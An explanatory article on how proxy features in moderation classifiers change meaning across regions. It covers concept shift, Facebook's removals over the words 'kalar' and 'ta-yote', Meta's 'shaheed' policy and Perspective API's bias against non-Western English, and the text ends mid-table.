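# When a sign of harm or intent means something different in another region

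## How the same feature can indicate different things in different places

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from past examples how to sort new cases. Platforms use classifiers to find hateful posts, employers to rank applicants, welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate, and armies to choose targets. These users usually want to identify a quality that nobody can record directly, such as hatred, merit, dishonesty or membership of an armed group. Developers instead supply what they can record, including words, gestures, addresses and phone logs, and the program learns which of these went together with the hidden quality in its examples. Because those examples come from particular places, an organization that uses the program elsewhere assumes that a word or habit indicates the same thing there, and sometimes it does not.

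### Proxies and accusations

A *proxy feature* is something a system can observe and uses in place of something it cannot observe. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (2024) gives temperature as an example of a poor proxy for the "beauty" of the weather. Writers on discrimination often use "proxy" more narrowly. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), a proxy is a feature that stands in for a sensitive or prohibited attribute, as a postal code can stand in for ethnicity. The wider sense is the relevant one for changes between regions, because there the system cannot observe the harm or intent itself. A feature can be a proxy in both senses. For example, a welfare office that treats a postal code as a sign of fraud may also be singling out an ethnic group.

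A *normatively loaded proxy* is a proxy feature that a system treats as a sign of harm, guilt, bad intent or lack of merit. An error based on such a proxy is an accusation as well as a wrong prediction. If a classifier mistakes a phrase for a sign of hatred, the person who used it is accused of hatred. Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, made many such errors. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports nearly half a million false accusations of welfare fraud and describes people struggling to get any human being to listen to them.

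Philosophers disagree about when an error of this kind becomes a wrong. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, discuss Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanors on her record. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, gave her a score of 8 and gave a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted third. One author finds it intuitive that the score would have wronged Borden even if nobody had acted on it or made it known, and the other does not.

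*Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) argues that beliefs can wrong people but degrees of confidence cannot, because forming a belief closes inquiry while adjusting a degree of confidence leaves it open. Applied to classifiers, this would distinguish a score from a flag. A score of "45% likely to be fraud" leaves room for a second look, while the word "fraud" in a case file tends not to. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* takes the opposing view that a person who reasons badly holds an unjustified belief but typically wrongs nobody by reasoning that way. The disagreement matters mainly for scores that sit unread in a database. Once a platform deletes a post or an office stops a payment, both sides can object to that act without a theory of belief.

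### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians describe a move between regions with two quantities, P(X) and P(Y|X). X stands for the features of a case and Y for its outcome, here harmful or harmless. P(X) is how often each combination of features occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the features. The *training region* is the place or community whose data and judgments shaped the system, and the *deployment region* is the one where an organization uses it.

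Covariate shift: P_train(X) ≠ P_deploy(X), while P_train(Y|X) = P_deploy(Y|X)

Concept shift: P_train(Y|X = x) ≠ P_deploy(Y|X = x) for at least some values x

Under covariate shift, a word becomes more or less common, but each use of it is as informative as before. Under concept shift, the word becomes a better or worse sign, or a sign of something else. The formula for concept shift follows Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which covers software that predicts what students know, uses the terms slightly differently. It reserves "concept drift" for cases where P(X) stays the same, and adds label shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less frequent while P(X|Y) stays the same. According to that paper, concept shift is the hardest of these to adapt to because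 P(Y|X) is what a model trained on labeled examples estimates.

Moving from one region to another seldom causes only one kind of shift. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an unrecorded factor influences both the features and the outcome, a change in that factor can shift P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) at once.

Concept shift is also common. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work that found it to be the main source of lost performance across a wide range of real datasets. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) ties it to missing variables, which are common in tables of facts about people. According to the same paper, image recognition should mostly involve covariate shift, because people label images consistently. That assumption is plausible for a label like "dog" but much less safe for one like "offensive".

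The definition compares P(Y|X = x) in two regions, so x has to occur in both, but a slur or an idiom may exist in only one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that existing theory leaves concept shift ill-defined when this happens. Its own definition first matches cases across the two regions by optimal transport, which pairs two distributions so that the total distance between matched cases is as small as possible, and then compares the outcomes of those cases. This gives a unique number even where the regions do not share the same feature values, but the number depends on the measure of distance chosen.

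### Three causes of a change of meaning

*Change of meaning* refers to any case in which a proxy indicates something different in the deployment region. The formula for concept shift represents the change but not its cause, and there are at least three possible causes.

The first is statistical. The feature and the harm are the same in both regions, but they occur together more often in one than in the other. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a mosquito bite, which is a nuisance on a summer holiday in Europe but can mean malaria in some African regions. Valdenegro-Toro classifies this as label shift because malaria is more common in those regions, but the probability of infection given a bite also differs.

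In a semantic change, the same feature refers to a different thing. Valdenegro-Toro notes that Chile and the Netherlands each have a supermarket chain called "Jumbo"; the two chains are different. A program that had learned from Chilean bank statements what a payment to Jumbo implies would, in the Netherlands, apply it to a different chain.

In a normative change, the local standard differs, even though everyone may agree on what the feature is and how often it occurs. Reddy and colleagues mention food stamps, the US benefit that helps poor households buy groceries. Each state applies its own eligibility rules, so the same facts about a household can support a valid claim in one state and an invalid one in another, and learning more about the household would not settle whether the claim is valid.

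Normative change is also the easiest to miss, because it can be detected only through the labels. If people from the training region label posts from the deployment region by their own standard, the measured P(Y|X) may be the same in both places, in which case the data will show no shift. To detect the shift, an organization needs *local labels*, which are judgments by people who know the deployment region or outcomes recorded there.

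Even within one community, the presence of a feature does not automatically mean that someone broke the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes covering dress, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and comments on an online forum. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people answered factual questions about each item, such as whether a dog was large, and another 20 read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

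The rules depended only on those facts, so the answers should have matched, but people found violations less often than the factual answers implied. The gap averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and was under 8 points for clothing and comments. Models that the team trained on the factual answers reported more violations than human judges did in all four settings. The participants were workers on one crowdsourcing site and the codes were fictional, so the sizes of the gaps may not apply elsewhere. The direction is still worrying, because a normatively loaded proxy is a recorded fact used as a verdict.

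### Three regions with the same count

An invented example shows how a change in a feature's meaning affects a working rule. Three regions, A, B and C, each produce 10,000 posts, 200 of them harmful. A feature, such as a particular phrase, appears in 178 posts in each region, and the platform flags every post that contains it.

Four measures describe how well that works. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful posts the rule flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless posts it does not flag. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as common the feature is among harmful posts as among harmless ones. In region A the feature appears in 80 of the 200 harmful posts (40%) and in 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones (1%), so the ratio is 40.

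| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the feature | 178 | 178 | 178 |
| Harmful posts among them | 80 | 7 | 2 |
| Harmless posts among them | 98 | 171 | 176 |
| Precision | 45% | 4% | 1% |
| Recall | 40% | 3.5% | 1% |
| Specificity | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 40 | 2.0 | 0.56 |

Monitoring the system by counting the feature would miss the difference between the three regions, because the count is 178 in each. The number of harmful posts is also the same, at 200. Only the overlap between the two differs, and measuring it requires labels. The count does respond to covariate shift, even though the rule may still be working as well as ever. If a fourth region had the phrase in 356 posts, 160 of them harmful, the count would double but the precision would still be 45%.

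Specificity hardly changes between regions A and C, and overall accuracy (the share of all posts that the rule sorts correctly) falls only from 97.8% to 96.3%, because most posts are harmless and lack the feature. But the share of flagged authors who did nothing wrong rises from 55% to 99%. When a proxy is normatively loaded, flagging an author amounts to an accusation, so this figure is the share of accusations that are false.

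Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common harm is. Multiplying the odds that any post is harmful by the likelihood ratio gives the odds that a flagged post is harmful. In region A, multiplying 200 to 9,800 by 40 gives 80 to 98. In a region with only 20 harmful posts in 10,000 and the same ratio of 40, the rule would flag 8 harmful posts and about 100 harmless ones, a precision of 7%. P(Y|X) has changed there, so this is concept shift by the formula, even though the phrase separates harmful from harmless posts just as well as in region A. Low precision with a high ratio points to rare harm, whereas in region B both precision and the ratio have fallen sharply.

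Nobody's behavior has to change for region A to turn into region B. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out why. The probability that an observer measures is an average over hidden circumstances, weighted by how common each circumstance is locally. For a hidden circumstance u:

P(harm | feature) = Σ_u P(harm | feature, u) × P(u | feature)

Let u be whether the author belongs to a harassment campaign. Suppose that 90% of members' posts containing the phrase are harmful, and that none of other people's are. If members wrote 89 of the 178 posts, about 80 are harmful, as in region A. If they wrote 8, about 7 are harmful, as in region B, and if they wrote 2, about 2 are harmful, as in region C. The first factor in the formula, the rate of harm for members and for others, is the same in all three regions. Only the second factor, the share of posts written by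 members, changes. Zuo and Wang also simulated a proxy for an unobserved cause. As expected, including the proxy improved predictions while its link to the cause held, and made them worse once the link was disturbed strongly enough.

### Weakened signs and reversed signs

Regions B and C differ in kind. In region B the feature is a *weakened* sign. A post with the phrase is still about twice as likely to be harmful as a post picked at random (4% against 2%), though the phrase is now far too feeble to justify an accusation. In region C the sign has *reversed*. A flagged post is less likely to be harmful than a random one, and the platform would do slightly better by flagging posts at random. (These figures stand for true rates. In a mere sample, 2 harmful posts where chance alone would give between 3 and 4 would prove nothing.)

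Weakening is familiar from medicine. Lyu and colleagues, comparing data from before and after the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, recovered a weaker association between respiratory failure and hospitalization with COVID-19. Reversal has a recent formal definition from computer security, where analysts try to recognize attacks in telemetry, the logs of logins, running programs and network traffic. Rahman (2026), in *CSTS*, takes the average value of a feature f among malicious cases (y = 1) and subtracts its average among benign ones (y = 0):

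Δ(f) = E[f | y = 1] − E[f | y = 0]

A feature has *semantic orientation stability* between two environments if Δ(f) has the same sign in both. For a feature that is either present or absent, the averages are the shares of posts that contain it. Δ(f) is therefore 0.40 − 0.01 = +0.39 in region A, about +0.018 in region B and about −0.008 in region C. The orientation is unstable between A and C but stable between A and B, even though 171 of the 178 accusations in region B are false. Rahman adds that a large loss of strength can also damage a detector even if the sign stays the same. This caveat matters as much as the definition for normatively loaded proxies.

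Rahman separates this failure from a more mundane one, in which a detector breaks because a vendor renamed or dropped a field in its logs. The problem appeared even in a test on two synthetic company networks whose fields matched perfectly. Rahman trained a detector of previously unknown attacks on one network, and it scored an AUROC of 0.459 on the other. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing, and anything lower means the detector tends to rank benign cases above malicious ones. Several features that describe how densely machines connect had changed direction between the two networks. The test is weak evidence because the detector scored only 0.520 on the network it was trained on, barely better than guessing, but the definition of the failure doesn't depend on this result.

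### Why the training region cannot reveal the difference

Suppose developers train a model on region A alone. Training fits the model's predictions to region A's labels, but two hypotheses fit those labels equally well: that the phrase indicates harm in general, and that it indicates harm in region A. No post from region A can distinguish between them, so training doesn't favor the second, more cautious one. Ten million more posts from region A would make the 45% estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether it holds in other regions.

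Unlabeled posts from the new region help only sometimes. A shift may change how features vary together, and some methods look for such changes. But Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of unlabeled data is sufficient when two shifts change the data in the same way but call for different choices of features. With a single phrase whose count stays at 178, these methods have no change to detect.

Pooling the regions does not solve the problem if the model cannot use the region as an input. Across A, B and C, the phrase appears in 534 posts, 89 of them harmful, so a pooled model would learn a precision of 17%, which is wrong in all three regions. Pooling can even reverse the apparent relationship. Reddy and colleagues built an example in which the outcome rises with the feature inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a falling trend.

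A strong correlation in one region doesn't establish that a feature will indicate the same thing in another. *proxymate* (2026) describes a tool that Meta has used to vet proxy outcomes, which are measurements that stand in for the result an analyst cares about. The tool has one level of validation for how well a proxy measures individual cases and a separate level for whether it carries over to another domain. In two of its production applications, the tool rejected every candidate proxy.

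High confidence does not prevent this error, because the model's confidence is also an estimate from region A. A model is well calibrated if about 45% of the posts it gives a 45% probability turn out to be harmful. A model that is perfectly calibrated in region A will still give 45% to the 178 posts in region B, where the right figure is 4%. If the phrase appears with other signs that pushed the score to 95% in region A, the model will also give 95% in region B, whatever those signs indicate there.

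Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment in which researchers corrupted test images more and more severely. As the corruption increased, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened for several methods of estimating uncertainty, though ideally the two would have dropped together. Valdenegro-Toro also took a network trained on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty was usually higher for the clothing, as it should be, but for some garments it was very low.

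Those were favorable conditions for a warning, because a blurred photograph or a shoe looks different from anything in the training data, and methods that detect unfamiliar inputs depend on such differences. Posts in region B may look just like posts from region A, with the same phrase appearing at the same rate in similar sentences. A model can then correctly classify them as familiar and still misinterpret what they mean.

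## The words "kalar" and "shaheed" on Facebook

Facebook has at least twice removed many harmless posts because of a single word. In Myanmar in 2017 the word was "kalar", which can be a slur against Muslims but is also part of the Burmese words for chair and chickpea. The other word was "shaheed", an Arabic term that Facebook's parent company, Meta, translated as "martyr" and took as praise. The "kalar" removals broke Facebook's own policy, which allowed harmless uses, while the reviewers and software that removed harmless "shaheed" posts were applying the policy correctly.

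### A slur inside the word for "chair"

People in Myanmar use "kalar" for foreigners, but mostly for people of Indian origin and anything to do with their culture. According to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook 'ban' of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*, Buddhist nationalists turned the word into an insult for Muslims over the years. They aim it especially at the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the northwest. People still use the word in its older sense, so the word alone does not show whether a writer means it as an insult.

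In the post *Hard Questions*, Allan (2017), a Facebook vice president, explained that the company's policy was to remove "kalar" when somebody used it to attack a person or group, and to leave other uses alone.

In May 2017, Facebook began deleting posts that contained the characters for *kalar* but attacked nobody. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word 'Kalar' in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* lists everyday words that contain the same characters: *kalar htaing* (chair), *kalar pae* (split pea), *kalar oat* (camel) and *kalarkaar* (curtain). One man lost a post asking where he could cure his back pain, because the Burmese word for "cure" followed by the question particle looks just like the slur. Others lost posts that criticized extreme nationalism. After Aung Kaung Myat told his friends that Facebook was deleting the word, he could not post, like or share anything for 24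 hours. Another user told AFP that Facebook had blocked him for a joke about eating bean soup in a chair.

In the terms used earlier, the chair and curtain cases are semantic failures, because the characters refer to something else. The posts against racism are harder cases, because they contain the slur itself and only the rest of the sentence shows that the writer objects to it.

Facebook did not reply to AFP's questions, and Allan blamed the difficulty of understanding context but did not describe how the company had found the posts. Users concluded that software was searching for a string of characters, and the Toda Peace Institute reports widespread concern about this. The removals support the users' conclusion, because a Burmese reader would hardly take a question about back pain for an insult, whereas a program that looks only for the string would flag it.

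One user proposed that Facebook check the neighboring characters and exempt words such as "chair". That would have saved many posts, but a list of exempt words would also have let through insults comparing the Rohingya to camels. According to myanmarinternet.info's *Rohingya crisis*, people who dehumanized the Rohingya made this comparison because the Burmese word for camel contains the slur.

Someone who knew the country could have warned Facebook about both problems. Myanmar civil society groups briefed the company at its headquarters at least five times from 2014 on, according to the Toda Peace Institute, yet Facebook hired no Myanmar staff until early 2019. Allan wrote in June 2017 that the company had since managed to enforce the policy correctly, but gave no figures.

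### One word for a state and its people

By 2021 Facebook had a team of Burmese-speaking reviewers, but it still misread a common word. The case reached the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its advice on policy.

In April 2021, two months after Myanmar's military coup, an activist posted ideas for cutting off the army's money. The post mentioned Hong Kong and attached a swear word to "ta-yote", which can mean either China or Chinese people. Facebook banned profanity against people because of their national origin but allowed attacks on countries. Four reviewers from the Burmese team judged that the post broke the rule.

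In its *Myanmar bot* decision, the Oversight Board ordered Facebook to restore a post that used the word "ta-yote". The passage containing the word was about Chinese policy toward Hong Kong, and two translators, one inside Myanmar and one outside, had no doubt that "ta-yote" meant the Chinese state. About half a million people had seen the post, and none had reported it.

The reviewers agreed because Facebook had an unpublished default under which the phrase counted as an attack on Chinese people unless the author made clear that it referred only to the country or its government. The company had some reason for caution, since there were reports of rising anti-Chinese feeling after the coup and of Chinese people killed or hurt in an alleged arson attack on a factory in Yangon. But the default also made local knowledge less useful. The reviewers could read Burmese, but Facebook asked them whether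 the post broke its rule, and under the default an ambiguous word was enough for them to say it did. The Board recommended that Facebook provide its internal guidance in the language its reviewers work in.

The case began when software picked a reshared copy of the post for a sample that would be used to train a classifier. A reviewer labeled the copy as a violation, and Facebook deleted it. An automated account then traced the original post and sent it for review. One wrong label therefore led to the removal of a widely read political post.

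### "Shaheed" as praise by definition

Meta keeps an unpublished list of people and groups that it considers dangerous, partly copied from US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. Until December 2023, its policy banned "praise" of anyone in the most serious tier. Calling such a person "shaheed" always counted as praise, without the usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. A news outlet could quote somebody who used the word this way but could not do so itself. Users could apply the word to anybody else.

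When Meta (2023) asked the Board for advice, it explained that it had presumed "shaheed" expresses approval because the common English translation, "martyr", usually does. A martyr is someone who suffered or died for a justified cause. Meta's public rules gave "Timothy McVeigh is a martyr", about the Oklahoma City bomber, as an example of praise, and the Arabic version translated "martyr" as "shaheed". In effect, English was the training region, and through translation Meta applied the English word's meaning in places where people use the Arabic word differently.

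Meta acknowledged that English has no direct equivalent for "shaheed". Depending on the place and the speaker, a shaheed may be someone who died in battle, in an accident, while performing a religious duty, or too young. It is also a first name and, in some regions, a surname. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shootings. Reporters in Pakistan use the word for dead militants whose ideology they do not share, because that is the local custom.

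Meta estimated that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other single word or phrase on its platforms. It based this estimate on reports from its policy experts and reviewers, without statistical analysis. Better evidence comes from a two-month sample of reviewed content from the winter of 2021–22, in which the word was the largest single category of removals under the policy on dangerous people and organizations. Neither finding shows how many removals were mistakes. The Oversight Board later said Meta had unfairly taken down posts by millions of people, but it didn't give a count.

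Meta had worried about this since 2020, when it consulted 44 outside experts and groups but failed to settle on a new rule. In February 2023 it offered the Board three options: keep the ban; allow the word only in permitted contexts, such as news, and only if the post contained no further praise or "signal of violence"; or allow it in any context under that same condition.

### The Oversight Board's argument

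The Oversight Board published its answer, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, in March 2024, after a delay to study how people used the word following the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023 and during the war in Gaza. The Board applied a test from international human rights law, under which a restriction on speech must be clear, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. It accepted the aim of preventing terrorist violence and had some complaints about clarity, but it argued against the ban on the grounds that it was not necessary and proportionate.

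It began with examples of what the ban removed. One was a resident's complaint about potholes or other problems with a local road whose name included a listed person's name and the honorific "shaheed". The ban would also remove a government press release confirming a death and a human rights defender's account of a summary execution. Such posts do not contribute to the danger that justified the ban.

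The Board then argued that the damage extended beyond posts about listed people. When reviewers and software treat a word as forbidden, they check less carefully who it refers to. A family mourning a relative killed by terrorists might write "shaheed" and name the attackers in the same post. The policy allowed that post, but Meta was likely to remove it by mistake.

These harms were serious and fell mainly on Arabic speakers and on Muslims who speak other languages that have borrowed the word. Each violation brought a "severe strike", which leads to suspension faster than an ordinary strike. Journalists were most at risk in places where listed groups hold power and reporters can't avoid mentioning them.

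Individual cases link a wish for martyrdom to violence, but neither Meta nor its Oversight Board had found research showing that using the word "shaheed" causes violence. The Board concluded that the possible cumulative harm from the word did not outweigh the definite loss of speech from removing posts that used it.

A narrower rule could also give much of the same protection. The Board proposed that Meta remove a post calling a listed person "shaheed" only if it broke some other rule, for example by celebrating an attack, or if it contained one of three signals: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or advocacy of doing so), or a reference to an attack listed by Meta. Meta had suggested six signals, including military language and any mention of looting or arson, which the Board thought too broad. Reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation would still be allowed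 even if a signal was present, since newspapers often illustrate a militant's death with a photograph of him holding a gun.

One piece of the Board's evidence is weaker than it looks. Researchers examined more than 12,000 public posts containing "shaheed" after October 7 and found only two that supported Hamas. But nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties and mentioned no listed person or group, so the ban had never applied to them. The sample also included only posts that were still online, and Meta had been removing the posts that would have shown how people speak of listed militants. The study shows that harmless use of the word is very common, but it can't show what share of the removed posts were praise.

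A minority of the Board disagreed. Some members argued that terrorist organizations do use the word to glorify killers, and that this was danger enough. Others noted that nobody had good data on the harm or on the number of wrongful removals, and preferred to put safety first. The majority lacked the same data but gave more weight to speech. Meta was best placed to provide that data because it had access to the posts it had removed.

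### Meta's test and the rule since 2024

Meta tested the Board's three signals before it accepted the main recommendation. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* describes how policy and enforcement staff collected real posts from important markets and labeled them under draft guidance to see what would stay online if only those signals counted. In July 2024 Meta reported that the signals, together with its other rules, captured the most potentially harmful content without a disproportionate effect on speech. It agreed to adopt them in full, along with the exceptions. But it published neither the number of posts nor the error rates, so outsiders cannot check the result or whether it held equally across countries such as Pakistan and Egypt.

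The only published measure of the new rule comes from the Board's data team. According to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025), the team found 19.5% more daily posts containing "shaheed" among those with over 50,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the rule change as effectively ending the blanket ban. The increase in posts could mean that Meta was removing fewer of them or that people had become less afraid to use the word, but more deaths in the news could also have caused it. The figure counts every use of the word, whoever it refers to, and doesn't distinguish a complaint about a road from a eulogy for a bomber, so it is still unknown how well the new rule separates them.

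Users may also have trouble finding the rule. In October 2026, the public text of Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy mentioned neither "shaheed" nor the three signals. The signals limit what Meta may infer from that word, but the policy still allowed Meta to remove "unclear or contextless references" to the most dangerous people, and Meta's default is to remove content when the author's intention is unclear.

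The list matters as much as the word because it determines whom the rule covers. In a later decision on posts from Syria, the Oversight Board found that since February 2025 Meta had been applying an unpublished policy on how users could refer to President al-Sharaa or share his official statements. The Board ordered Meta to restore two posts and objected that users could not follow an unpublished rule.

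### From a rule to a training label

These cases involve three things that are easy to confuse. A written rule sets out which posts to remove. Automated matching searches for a fixed item, such as a string of characters or a copy of a known image. A trained classifier estimates how likely a post is to break the rules.

| | Written rule | Automated matching | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
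| "Kalar", 2017 | Remove attacks, allow other uses | Likely from the pattern of removals, but Facebook did not confirm it | No evidence of one |
| "Ta-yote", 2021 | No profanity against a people, with an unpublished default to removal | A bot traced the original post from a reshared copy | The first label was meant for training one |
| "Shaheed", until 2024 | Always praise when applied to a listed person | Lists of known violating content | An Arabic classifier made the first check |

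Reviewers apply Meta's rule and record which policy a post violates, and Meta uses their decisions to train and refine its classifiers. A classifier can also learn to associate a word with harm without such a rule, but here Meta supplied the association.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that 1,000 posts call a listed person "shaheed", and that 400 of them praise violence while 600 are news, complaints about roads and the like. Let Y = 1 if a post really is praise, and L = 1 if a reviewer labels it a violation. Under the ban the reviewers must label all 1,000, so for these posts

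P(Y = 1 | X) = 0.4, but P(L = 1 | X) = 1

A classifier can learn only the second quantity, because its training data doesn't include the first. If it flags all 1,000 posts, an audit against the rule will measure 100% precision, even though 600 of the accusations are false. Sending more posts to human reviewers won't help, because they will apply the same rule.

This also limits what greater transparency could have achieved. The Board asked Meta to publish the precision and recall of its classifiers by language, and Meta declined. Those figures would have helped find errors such as the removal of a mourning family's post, but not the errors that the ban itself required, because under the ban those removals counted as correct. To find those, Meta would have needed a second set of labels from people asked what the user meant, not whether the post broke the rule.

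The Integrity Institute's *Comment on Meta's Approach to the Term "Shaheed"* went further. It predicted that under any of Meta's three options, automated systems would learn to over-enforce on the word or on common names on the list, and it recommended that Meta stop using "shaheed" as a signal at all. The Board's compromise keeps the word as one part of a combination. How well a classifier applies that combination depends partly on whether Meta corrected or discarded the labels reviewers had produced under the ban. Meta did not discuss this in its reply. In 2023 it had expected the option closest to this compromise to need only an adjustment to the classifier, without much retraining.

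Outsiders also don't know the thresholds, the scores at which a classifier removes a post or sends it to a person. SMEX, an Arab digital rights group, criticized Meta's reply for leaving the thresholds unclear. Meta has since marked the Board's request for an explanation as complete. In its summary of the changes, Meta mentions the thresholds for restricting accounts but not the scores that trigger a removal.

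### The case for banning a word outright

The practical case for a blanket rule is strong because reviewers can apply it quickly, without guessing at anyone's motives. Meta argued that even if people could read every post containing "shaheed", they often could not determine the author's intent from it. A rule that depends on context also leads to mistakes, and Meta expected more of them under the option that required reviewers to establish a permitted context first.

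Speed is a smaller advantage than it first appears. Meta told the Board that all three of its options could work at scale, and that the crisis after October 7 had not changed this. The Board's version is somewhat harder to apply because it adds the exceptions. Meta warned that reviewers may struggle to tell whether a post with a photograph of an armed man is neutral discussion.

Consistency among reviewers is weak evidence that they are right, because a shared default produces agreement whether or not it is correct. In the "ta-yote" case, all four reviewers agreed, and by the Board's reading all four were wrong. Because the list of dangerous people is secret, people writing posts may also be unable to predict how a rule will apply, even if it looks simple to reviewers.

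The most serious argument concerns real incitement. CyberWell's *Shaheed* accepts that the word has legitimate uses, but reports that people on Meta's platforms often use it to praise or encourage terrorism. The Algemeiner's *Language Matters* (2024), an opinion article, warned that users would be able to honor the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar as a shaheed after his death. The Board's rule does allow this if the post contains no weapon, mention of an attack or other praise.

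However, the court cases Meta found are a poor argument for the ban. In Denmark and the United States, men in terrorism cases had written in private messages that they wanted to die as a shaheed. In Israel, a court convicted a poet over a line about following "the caravan of martyrs". Meta's rule covered only posts about people on its list, so it would not have covered the two men's messages, and probably not the poet's line either.

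Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on its precision and on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the share of caught posts that really are praise, H the harm of leaving one of those online, and C the harm of removing an innocent post. The ban does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

At region A's 45% precision in the earlier example, H needs to be only about 1.2 times C, but at region B's 4% it must be about 24 times C. A worldwide ban can therefore be justified in one region but not in another. Severe strikes make a ban harder to justify because they increase C. The best candidates for a ban are words that almost everybody in a region uses with hostility. Facebook decided that "moskal" and "khokhol", the nicknames that Ukrainians and Russians have for each other, were such words, and removed both after the conflict of 2014 began and people on both sides started reporting them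 as hate speech.

A ban also catches only people who use the word. Global Voices notes that users of Chinese platforms get around keyword censorship with new words and spellings, and much hatred needs no slur in the first place. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) followed 232 Facebook posts that the group considered serious enough to restrict under international law. Three-quarters contained slurs or mocked people's identity, but 61% accused a whole group of being criminals or terrorists, which anyone can do in ordinary vocabulary. (Many posts did both.)

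After a month, either Facebook or their authors had removed 132 of the posts. The group reported the other 100, and Facebook deleted 3, then another 13 after appeals, leaving 84 online. The sample is not representative, but it shows that wrongful removals in 2017 did not mean that Facebook had become too strict in Myanmar overall. A system that searches for the wrong sign can delete harmless posts, such as one about a chair, while missing hateful ones, such as one that calls every Rohingya a terrorist.

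## A toxicity classifier applied to tweets from seven countries

Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, also flagged harmless words and missed hostile ones. It takes a short text and returns a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and trained the service on comments that people had labeled. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

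Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, tested the service on language from outside the countries where most English training data comes from. They began with pairs of sentences from Indian online speech that differed only in the words shown here:

| Wording | Score | Alternative wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tamilian" | 0.74 | "Californian" | 0.17 |
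| "muslims" | 0.67 | "people" | 0.36 |
| "presstitutes" | 0.18 | "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
| "madarchod" | 0.10 | its English equivalent | 0.97 |

The first sentence, "You are a Tamilian!", only says that somebody is Tamil, yet it scored far above the same remark about a Californian. The last two rows show the opposite error. Perspective gave low scores to both "presstitute", an insult for journalists, and "madarchod", a common Hindi obscenity. Indian users often put such words into English sentences. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) lists this mixing of languages among the reasons that English-centered systems miss hate speech.

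### From 73 million tweets to a list of words

A few pairs could be flukes, so the researchers looked for such words systematically. They collected 73 million tweets written in 2018 and 2019 in India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. The samples ranged from 2.9 million tweets for Jamaica to 14.6 million for Mexico.

Within each country, they compared how often a word w appeared in tweets that Perspective scored as toxic and in the rest:

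δ(w) = log(odds of w in toxic-scored tweets) − log(odds of w in other tweets)

They adjusted this figure with a prior estimate of each word's frequency, so that very rare and very common words did not distort the ranking. Ordinary swear words rank near the top of such a list in every country. To remove them, the researchers kept only words that were unusually frequent in one country's toxic-scored tweets compared with a pool containing equal numbers of tweets from all seven. The remaining lists ranged from 260 words for Jamaica to 666 for India. The Indian list included "muslims", "journo", "goons" and "presstitutes".

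A word can be on the list because it raises the score itself or because it appears alongside other words that do. For example, people who abuse journalists may use the word "journo", so it could be on the list even if it doesn't raise Perspective's score.

### The 33 sentences

To find which words raised the score, the team wrote 33 template sentences containing "person" or a similar word, then replaced that word with each noun or name on the list. The original sentences' scores covered most of the scale. "I am going to the movies with a person" scored 0.12, "I really dislike person" 0.45 and "Person sucks" 0.89.

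Each word therefore had 33 new scores, one per sentence. The researchers sorted the words with k-means clustering, which groups items whose numbers are close together, and settled on four groups after trying between three and six. An average change per word would have been simpler, but it would have hidden the differences in pattern:

| Effect on the scores | Examples from India |
|---|---|
| Raised them, mostly in the middle of the scale | muslim, hindu, feminist, communist |
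| Raised nearly all of them to very high values | morons, bastards, imbecile |
| Raised the low ones, with less and less effect higher up | presstitute, terrorist, thug |
| Hardly changed them | journalist, wife, country, congi |

The last group mixes harmless words with insults unknown to the model, such as "congi", a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party. The insertion test shows whether a word moves the score, but someone who knows the language has to decide whether it should. Together, the two questions give four possibilities:

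| | The word should raise the score | The word should not raise the score |
|---|---|---|
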